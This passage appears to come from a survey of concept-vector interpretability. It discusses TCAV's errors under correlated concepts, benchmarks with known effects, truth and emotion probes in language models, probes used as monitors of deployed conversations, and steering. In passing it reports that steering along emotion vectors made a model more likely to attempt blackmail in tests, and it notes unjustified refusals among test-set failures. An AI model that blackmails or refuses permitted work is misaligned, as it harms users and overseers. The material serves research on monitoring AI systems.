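Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of bathrooms and showers. They pasted the same cut-out object into some of the pictures, at the same size and position, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the two kinds of room apart. They chose these rooms because networks easily confuse them, and the network ignored the object when the classes were easier to distinguish.

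The table also includes results for bars. "Difference without editing" compares the average outputs for pictures that already had the concept and pictures that didn't.

| Pictures | Concept's share in each class | Causal concept effect | Difference without editing | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
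| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because a TCAV score of 0.5 means no consistent effect, while the causal concept effect is a change in probability, where 0 means no effect on average. A TCAV score of 0.944 with a causal concept effect of 0.328 is therefore not an error in itself, but it would mislead a reader who took 0.944 to mean that the object nearly determined the answer.

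A fairer test of TCAV is to rank the networks, and TCAV puts the four room networks in the right order. However, the difference without editing gives the same order, and calculating it requires no concept vector. In these networks, the correlation in the training pictures and the network's reliance on the object rise together, so a measure of either would rank them correctly. For the bars with a 90% correlation, the network doesn't rely on the correlation despite its strength, yet TCAV gives the same score as for the network with an effect of 0.58.

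The pattern was similar for coloured digits. Each of the ten digits had its own typical colour, and the researchers varied how closely the pictures matched it. They measured the effect of colour as the average absolute change across the ten class probabilities. This can't exceed 0.2, because moving all the probability from one class to another changes two of the ten values by 1. The effect was 0.094 when the colours were most consistent and 0.058 when they were least consistent. The corresponding TCAV values were 0.160 and 0.117. Colour also had a larger effect on a deep network than on a small one.

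The researchers couldn't know the true effect of blond hair on a network that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female, so they estimated it with StarGAN, an image generator that can change hair colour realistically. When 99% of the women and 50% of the men in the training set were blond, the estimated effect was 0.176 and the TCAV score was 0.953.

### Red triangles

The bars show that a correlation can mislead TCAV when a picture contains one object with two properties. Nicolson and colleagues built a more flexible test, Elements, their dataset of synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. They control the colour, texture, size and position of each shape. One of the classes, "striped triangles", depends only on whether the picture contains a striped triangle.

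They trained networks on three versions:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, although triangles could also have other colours.
- In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red.

In the first version, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. In the second, their cosine similarity was slightly positive. In the third, it was nearly as high as the similarity between two "red" vectors made with different random negatives, so the vectors for the two concepts were almost interchangeable.

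For "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores across several layers only for "striped" and "triangle", which is correct. The second network also had high scores for "red".

The second network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably doesn't use red and that the high score comes from the association between the vectors. Their evidence does show that the network doesn't require red, since otherwise it would have missed the blue and green triangles.

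Accuracy can't distinguish a network that ignores red from one that treats it as additional evidence for "striped triangles". Everything red in this dataset is a triangle, so adding a little to the "striped triangles" logit for red stripes would never cause a mistake. Recolouring the red triangles in the test pictures and measuring the change in the logit would show whether the network uses red. This would be quick, because the dataset's generator takes only 0.004 seconds per picture.

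#### Entanglement with well-chosen examples

Careful selection of examples doesn't always prevent this problem, because a correlation in the training data can affect the network as well as the vector. Suppose training on the second dataset produces a layer with two numbers:

r = 1 if the shape is red, and 0 if not

t = min(1, s + 0.5r)

where s is 1 for a triangle and 0 for a square. The number t represents the evidence for a triangle. Red counts as half of the full evidence, but t can't exceed 1. The "triangle" logit is 10t.

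| Shape | Activation (r, t) | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue square | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Red square | (1, 0.5) | 5 |
| Blue triangle | (0, 1) | 10 |
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | 10 |

To get a clean contrast, an analyst compares red squares with blue squares that are otherwise identical. The mean difference is (1, 0.5), which scales to the unit vector (0.89, 0.45). The logit's gradient is (0, 10), so the sensitivity is 4.5 for every triangle. The TCAV score is therefore 1, even though recolouring a triangle doesn't change the logit.

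The examples are sound, but red squares never occurred in training, so the network was never penalised for failing to set t to 0 for them. In the first version of Elements, red squares were as common as red triangles, so training would have penalised a network that treated red as evidence of a triangle.

The vector correctly describes how red affects squares, since adding red to a square raises the "triangle" logit by 5. The analyst's mistake is to apply this result to triangles, which violates the fourth premise. If she had compared red triangles with blue ones, the vector would have been (1, 0) and the sensitivity zero, and she would have concluded that colour doesn't affect the "triangle" logit for the triangles in the test set.

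The third version of Elements had no blue triangles in its training set, so she couldn't make that comparison using pictures like the ones the network was trained on. She could draw blue triangles herself, but they would be new to the network, and its response would partly reflect how it handles new combinations. Penalising the overlap between vectors, as in the study of beards and neckties, would separate the vectors for "red" and "triangle" but wouldn't show which concept the network relied on.

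### Limits of editing pictures

When people ask whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, most want to know whether its output would change if the stripes in the picture were changed. Editing the picture tests this and, unlike TCAV, needs only the network's outputs. But the edit has to change the concept and nothing else, which is often difficult and sometimes impossible.

Goyal and colleagues point out that their definition assumes one concept can be set while all the others stay the same, which may not hold for mutually exclusive concepts. A bar can't become red without ceasing to be green, so they measured the effect of the bar being red instead of green. They also describe the ideal test of whether gender affects a classifier for doctors, which would replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. Someone still has to decide whether hair length and make-up should change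 too. An analyst makes the same decision when choosing photographs for a "female" concept vector.

Averaging over pictures can hide an effect. If a pasted object raises the output by 0.5 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, the causal concept effect is 0, although the network responds strongly in every case. An analyst can avoid this by also reporting the effect for each picture.

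#### Editing with a generative model

When Goyal and colleagues couldn't paint or paste the concept into a picture themselves, they used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and generates a picture from such a list. Theirs also took the class and the concept as inputs, so they could change the concept while keeping the list the same.

The concept's effect was estimated in two ways. In the first, the model generated two pictures from the same list of random numbers, one with the concept and one without. For the four room networks, the estimates were 0.154, 0.310, 0.543 and 0.651, all close to the true values in the table. In the second, the model compressed a real photograph and regenerated it with the concept changed. These estimates were 0.078, 0.291, 0.262 and 0.345, which missed about half of the effect in the two most biased cases. The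 second method did even worse on one set of bars, estimating 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39. Perhaps the compressed list still contained traces of the original concept, so changing the label only partly changed the picture.

The generative model can also add things that often appear with the concept. If cars often appear next to bicycles in its training photographs, a model told to add a bicycle may add a car too, and the measured effect will include the car's. A "striped" vector that also captures clothing has the same error, but here the analyst can look at the edited picture and may notice the car.

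Goyal and colleagues propose two checks, which they ran on the digits. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and the measured effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a meaningless label, assigned by coin toss, should have almost no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. A model that fails these checks is probably unreliable. But a model that adds a car with every bicycle could pass both, because neither check involves two correlated concepts.

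Some unintended changes are invisible. Kim and colleagues altered a non-zebra photograph imperceptibly, and the network classified it as a zebra with 99% confidence. Although they chose that change deliberately, a network could also respond to the accidental traces an editing model leaves. The analyst can check this by having the editing model regenerate each photograph without changing the concept. Any change in the network's output then comes from the editing process.

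A defender of TCAV could fairly reply that conceptual sensitivity was never meant to predict the result of an edit. It can still be useful when no edit is possible, or when an analyst wants to know at which layer a concept starts to matter. But *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes a high score as evidence that a concept is important to a prediction, and readers will naturally take this to mean that the prediction would change without the concept. An analyst who hasn't edited any pictures should say only that the logit rises along the vector.

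### Benchmarks with known effects

A benchmark with known effects lets researchers compare many explanation methods on the same networks. TCAV has done well on one image benchmark of this kind and badly on the text benchmarks.

#### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) describes BAM, whose method of pasting objects Goyal and colleagues adapted. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appeared equally often in each kind of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 pairs. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

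Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An explanation method should therefore give the objects much more importance in the first network than in the scene network. TCAV showed the largest difference in importance, just ahead of GradCAM, a common method for making saliency maps.

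They also trained ten networks to classify scenes, varying how much a dog revealed about the scene. In the first network's training pictures, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. In the second's, every picture of two kinds of scene contained a dog. Each later network had dogs in one more kind of scene, until the tenth had them in all ten and a dog gave no information about the scene. They then removed the dogs from the bamboo forests. Accuracy fell from 97% to 78% for the first network and from 95% to 81% for the sixth, but hardly changed for the seventh to tenth. Of all the methods they compared, TCAV correlated best with these drops.

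This is a good result under favourable conditions. The concept examples were 100 pictures with a pasted dog, and the negatives were 100 scenes without one. Both sets matched the style of the training pictures and differed mainly in the dog, so the contrast was about as clean as possible. The network also relied on the dog less as the dog became a less useful clue, as in the room networks. BAM contains no network that ignores a strong clue, as the network trained on the coloured bars did, so it doesn't test for the error that Goyal and colleagues found.

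BAM also tests only relative importance. It can show that dogs matter more to one network than to another, but not whether a score of 0.8 for a single network is too high. Nicolson and colleagues add that, with real photographs, it is hard to know how each concept relates to the classes or how similar the concepts are to each other, which is one reason they built Elements.

The melanoma networks described earlier are a harder test on real images, and TCAV missed the known target in some of them.

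#### Restaurant reviews

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, a worker might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" and leave the rude waiter in place. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other people then judged each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

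The researchers trained networks to predict a review's star rating and measured how the prediction changed after each edit. When an edit changed the description of the food from bad to good, the rating predicted by BERT, a widely used language model, rose by 1.90 stars on average, and human ratings rose by 1.84. The same change for service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98, so BERT gave service more weight than people did.

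Several explanation methods then predicted the change for each edit. TCAV and most of the other methods did worse than a very simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the network's outputs for the two reviews.

The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. Suppose a review doesn't mention the food, and one edit adds praise for it while another adds a complaint. The edits have opposite effects, but TCAV gives the same list of sensitivities for "food" in that review for both edits, so it can't be accurate for both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline has information about which edit is made and TCAV doesn't.

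That can't be the whole explanation, because a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) lacks the same information and still tied with the baseline at predicting the direction of the change. Like TCAV, INLP fits linear classifiers to a network's activations. It then removes everything the classifiers can detect and runs the rest of the network, whereas TCAV takes a tiny step along a vector. This suggests that directions learned from examples can contain useful information about a concept's effect, and that some of TCAV's difficulty comes from using a very small change to predict the effect of a large one.

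#### Texts generated from a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that human edits are an imperfect standard, because a rewritten review is only one person's guess at what the customer would have written. They instead define the process that produces each text. Equations determine concepts such as a job applicant's gender, education and work experience, and a language model writes a personal statement from them. The researchers then change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have the same model write the text again with the same template and background details.

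Unlike repainting a bar, changing an applicant's gender in their equations can also change education and work experience, because gender influences both. The measured effect includes these indirect consequences, which Goyal and colleagues' definition excludes. A researcher should hold education fixed to find out whether a network reacts to the mention of gender, but let it change to find out how the network's decisions would differ if the applicant had been a man.

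Toker and colleagues tested TCAV only in combination with ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among several concepts. For two networks, they list the three concepts with the largest true effects next to the three that each method ranked highest. The combined method found one of the three for each network, about what random guessing among the eight concepts would find on average. A method that compares similar texts found two for one network and all three for the other. Two networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the combined method's failure could come from ConceptSHAP as well as from the concept vectors.

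The choice of standard also affected other methods. On the restaurant reviews, asking a language model to rewrite the text had been more accurate than comparing similar texts, but here it was less accurate. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model is good at imitating how a person would edit a short review, which helps when human edits define the right answer. A method's score therefore depends partly on what the benchmark's designers count as changing a concept.

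## Concept vectors in language models learned from written examples

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Analysts make vectors for concepts such as truth, anger or danger in these models too, usually from short example texts that they write themselves or have another model write.

The senses in which a concept can lie outside the training data apply differently to language models. A language model has one output number per token, so "happy" is one of its labels, but no label marks a training text as happy or true. Most developers don't publish their training text, so an analyst usually can't check whether it included her examples, though it almost certainly included other examples of anger and truth. The important difference is therefore between the kind of text she uses, which may be a thousand sentences built on one template,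 and the long, untidy conversations people have with the model. "Out-of-distribution" here mostly refers to this difference between artificial examples and natural use. It puts two premises at risk, that the examples give a clean contrast and that the direction has a constant meaning.

### From texts to a vector

At each layer, a language model computes one activation per token, so the analyst has to choose a token as well as a layer. In most of these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, therefore use the last token of each statement, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. They subtract the average activation, fit a linear classifier, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones, and use its weights as the truth vector.

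For emotions, researchers tend to average over many tokens. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) describes vectors for 23 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Another language model wrote 125 short stories for each emotion, five on each of 25 topics. The researchers averaged the activations at layer 21 of 32 and calculated

vector for an emotion = average over its stories − average over the stories for all 23 emotions

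As with a relative concept vector, related concepts are the negatives, and anything all the stories share cancels out. Topics largely cancel too, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 25 topics in equal numbers.

The stories also had to convey the emotion without using its name or a direct synonym. Otherwise the word would appear in most of the stories for that emotion and in few of the others, and the vector could track the word instead of the emotion. This rule doesn't exclude other features that often accompany the emotion. If angry characters in the stories tend to slam doors and speak in short sentences, the vector will partly reflect both.

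van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, use projection to remove general features of language. They take 40 neutral stories, find the main directions in which these differ from one another, and subtract each emotion vector's components along those directions. This is the correction that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied to their "car" vector, repeated for several directions. It could remove the difference between formal and chatty prose, if the neutral stories vary in that way. It would probably leave the slammed doors, since neutral stories rarely contain any.

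### When wording stands in for truth

Negation is the clearest textual counterpart of the clothing problem. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on held-out statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes for layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all the true statements below the false ones.

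A layer could produce this result by encoding whether the city and the country match. A match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Held-out accuracy on plain statements can't show whether the layer encodes truth or matching, because the two always coincide in those statements.

Following work by Bürger and colleagues (2024), Poulis and colleagues measured two directions in each layer. One marks truth in every statement, and the other reverses when the statement is negated. Write t = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n = 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

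t·g + t·n·m

where g is the general shift and m is the one that reverses. Subtracting false from true gives 2(g + m) for plain statements and 2(g − m) for negated ones. If g and m are at right angles, the cosine between these two vectors is

(‖g‖² − ‖m‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖m‖²)

At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general one about 10%. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths, the cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements is −0.28 / 0.48 = −0.58, so a vector learned from plain statements points largely the wrong way for negated ones. At layer 12 the shares were about equal, so the cosine is about zero. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

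If each group has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, m cancels and the mean difference is 2g. Mixing the examples this way removes the confounder, as long as the layer encodes g. But the analyst first has to recognize that negation could be a confounder, just as someone working with pictures has to recognize that clothing could be one.

Topic, length and tone cause the same problem. The analyst can control topic most easily, by writing two replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without it. A vector that responds only to the request then does no better than chance at telling the replies apart. Such pairs don't control tone or length. If the harmless replies are usually refusals, for instance, a vector that detects short apologies separates the two groups as well as one that detects harm.

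### Truth across cities, sums and lists

Poulis and colleagues then tested whether a truth vector from one kind of statement works on other kinds. They used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements each. Some statements were about which country a city is in, some were about how many cities in a list are in a given country ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names), and some were arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

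At layer 25, a vector fitted to one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler statements about cities. The two kinds of text share almost no words, so shared wording can hardly explain the result. This is the study's best evidence that a truth vector can represent something general.

The vectors did badly on statements that required more steps than the ones they were fitted to. One fitted to lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five, although a vector fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82, so the layer did contain usable information about their truth. Transfer from two-step to three-step sums was also poor, with an AUROC below 0.65. That result is harder to interpret because the layer separated true three-step sums from false ones poorly, so there may have been little information for any vector to capture. The harder statements are also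 longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length.

Putting the instruction "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the results. The new vectors for the simpler city statements were nearly perpendicular to the old ones, and transfer sometimes improved. Vectors from two-step sums, for example, worked poorly on city statements without an instruction but averaged 0.96 with one. An analyst who fits a vector to statements without an instruction can't assume it will work when a user asks the model to judge them.

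*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether truth vectors learned from simple statements also work for question answering. According to Poulis and colleagues, the vectors carried over well to logical changes such as negation, but less well to questions from standard benchmarks. They think the number of reasoning steps may be part of the reason. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single task failed on other tasks but improved when the examples came from more than 40 datasets.

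### From generated conversations to collected ones

Developers want to use such vectors to monitor conversations in deployed systems. Labelled examples of the worst cases are scarce there, so developers often have a language model write the examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested how well this works for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

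Four language models each wrote 600 conversations per concept from a given prompt. The probes trained on these conversations used layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, applied one direction at every token and took a weighted average of the results. Checkervarty tested them on 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, built mostly from existing collections that included medical notes and requests to AI assistants. Probes fitted directly to the test sets had an AUROC of about 0.98, so the layer encoded all three concepts well, and any lower score from the first probes was due to the generated conversations.

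When the generating models had only a definition of the concept and one pair of examples, the instruction probes averaged 0.71 even with 590 conversations. More detailed prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, so Checkervarty could leave out the examples written for one test set and measure how much the others improved results on it. The second column below gives this improvement as a share of the improvement from the whole set of examples. The last two columns give the AUROC of probes fitted to one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds from the same source. All the figures in the table are medians.

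| Concept | Improvement without the matching kind | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes situation | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | about 67% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The high-stakes vectors therefore carried over well from artificial examples to kinds of text not found in those examples, but the instruction vectors didn't. This is probably because "failed to follow the instruction" covers several kinds of failure. The test sets include unjustified refusals, replies that contradict a document and replies that embellish one, and a direction that detects refusals won't necessarily detect embellishment.

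The last two columns also show that tests on generated text are too optimistic. For every concept, transfer between kinds was at least 0.11 better among generated conversations than among collected ones. A shortage of collected examples is unlikely to explain this for high-stakes situations, which had 1,908 collected examples, compared with 600 in each generated set. Perhaps the generating model expresses a concept in much the same way across settings, so a vector that captures its habits works for all its conversations.

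Two features of the design favour the probes. First, Checkervarty used a separate set of labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop fitting, so even the probes fitted to generated text relied partly on collected text. Second, the test sets did not all control for topic equally well. Most of those for harm, and all of those for instructions, paired replies to the same request, but stakes depend on the situation rather than the reply. A high-stakes probe could therefore gain accuracy from words such as "emergency" that appear across many settings.

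#### Stories from two authors

Whether a concept shows up can depend on which model writes the examples. Van der Ben and colleagues had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions. They made emotion vectors in both models from both sets of stories. At each layer, they found the direction along which the 171 vectors differed most and compared it with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. However, the best correlation across layers was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of story writer and tested model.

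They compared the second main direction with ratings of arousal, which is high for rage and low for calm. With Gemma's stories, the highest correlations were 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With Apertus's stories, they were 0.17 and 0.21. With 171 emotions, chance produces a correlation of 0.17 or more, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Because 0.17 was the highest correlation among 31 layers, it is weak evidence that the direction is related to arousal.

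If the researchers had used only the Apertus stories, they would have concluded that arousal hardly shaped the emotion vectors of either model. By testing each model with each set of stories, they found that the stories were responsible for this result, much as comparing ADE20k and Pascal showed that the choice of picture collection matters.

### Directions that change meaning

Researchers were concerned before these studies that a direction could mean different things in different texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about what a song meant. The top sentences in one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those in a collection of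 novels described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Two people looked for patterns in lists of sentences without knowing whether each list held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. So a direction's top sentences can look meaningful even when the direction was chosen at random.

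Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences near one another in activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together, and therefore similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. The researchers didn't study vectors fitted to a chosen concept, which are more likely to be meaningful than random directions. But their results are a strong reason to check such a vector on several datasets.

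#### The same question before and after a conversation

A vector can also stop working within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions on basic facts. "Yes" was right as often as "no", which removed one obvious confounder. They supplied both answers to each question in turn, recorded the activation at the answer, and fitted a linear classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. They summarised its results as

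margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

The subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers both answers equally. A negative margin means that, overall, the classifier scores wrong answers higher.

They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few exchanges, the margin for held-out questions became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the vector may have represented the answer the model was expected to give. That answer is normally the true one, and the two coincided in every original example.

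To separate the two, they fitted a new vector to examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Even with the new vector, the margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, though it stayed roughly the same for the general questions.

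The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In a conversation where two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect, and so did the same conversations in the smallest of the three versions of the model that Lampinen and colleagues tested. They interpret these results as role play.

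The reversal has two possible explanations. The new vector may still have captured a property that correlates with truth, such as "true according to the character who is speaking", which the opposite-day examples did not separate from truth. Or the layer may have changed how it encodes truth. One could test this by fitting a classifier to right and wrong answers from several such conversations and applying it to a new one. If it classified the new answers correctly, the layer would still encode truth in a stable direction, and the original examples would have been too narrow.

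On either explanation, the vector would make a poor lie detector for these conversations, because it fails when the model has started to make false claims. The researchers tested only a few conversations. The right answers about machine consciousness are also open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the more convincing case.

### Steering

A probe's accuracy shows what a layer contains, but not whether the later layers respond to it. To test that, researchers add the vector to the activation at the chosen layer while the model writes:

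new activation = old activation + αv

Here α sets the strength. Researchers then read or rate the resulting text. This method, called steering, resembles conceptual sensitivity, but it takes a large step and examines the effect on a whole text instead of one logit.

According to van der Ben and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along emotion vectors. This changed the model's preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail in tests, which is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. Van der Ben's team didn't steer their two models, so their correlations don't establish whether those models use the directions the team found.

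A steering effect can still come from a confounder. Suppose an analyst makes a vector for honesty, but her honest examples contain a larger number of cautious phrases, such as "I'm not certain". The layer has one number for honesty and one for caution, and her vector is (0.6, 0.8). Steering with α = 5 adds 3 to the honesty number and 4 to the caution number. Now suppose only the caution number affects the text, and readers rate a reply half a point more honest for each unit of caution. The rating rises by 2 points because of caution alone, but the analyst concludes that she has found the model's honesty vector.

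She could discover the mistake by steering along caution alone, (0, 1), with α = 4, which would raise the rating by the same 2 points. Steering along (1, 0) would have no effect. A random vector of the same length is also a useful control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction can change the text.

Steering also has an advantage over a probe, because the output may show other features that the vector carries along with the intended concept. Erogullari and colleagues' original "wearing necktie" vector added moustaches to generated faces, and a steered text may likewise become longer, more formal or full of apologies. The analyst should rate those features as well as the intended one. For emotions, she should also check whether steering does more than make the emotion's name appear more often.

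Even when a vector captures just the intended concept, steering shows only that adding the vector to the model's activations can change the text. The model may not use that direction when it answers normally. Removing the activations' component along the vector tests this more directly, but it also removes any other concept mixed into the vector. Editing the concept in the prompt, as CEBaB does with restaurant reviews, measures the concept's effect without a vector.

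The effect of steering can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another vector to the activation just before the answer, to predict whether the answer to a general question was "yes". Steering along this vector was meant to push the model towards "yes". It did so with no earlier conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but after the one about chakras it pushed the model towards "no".
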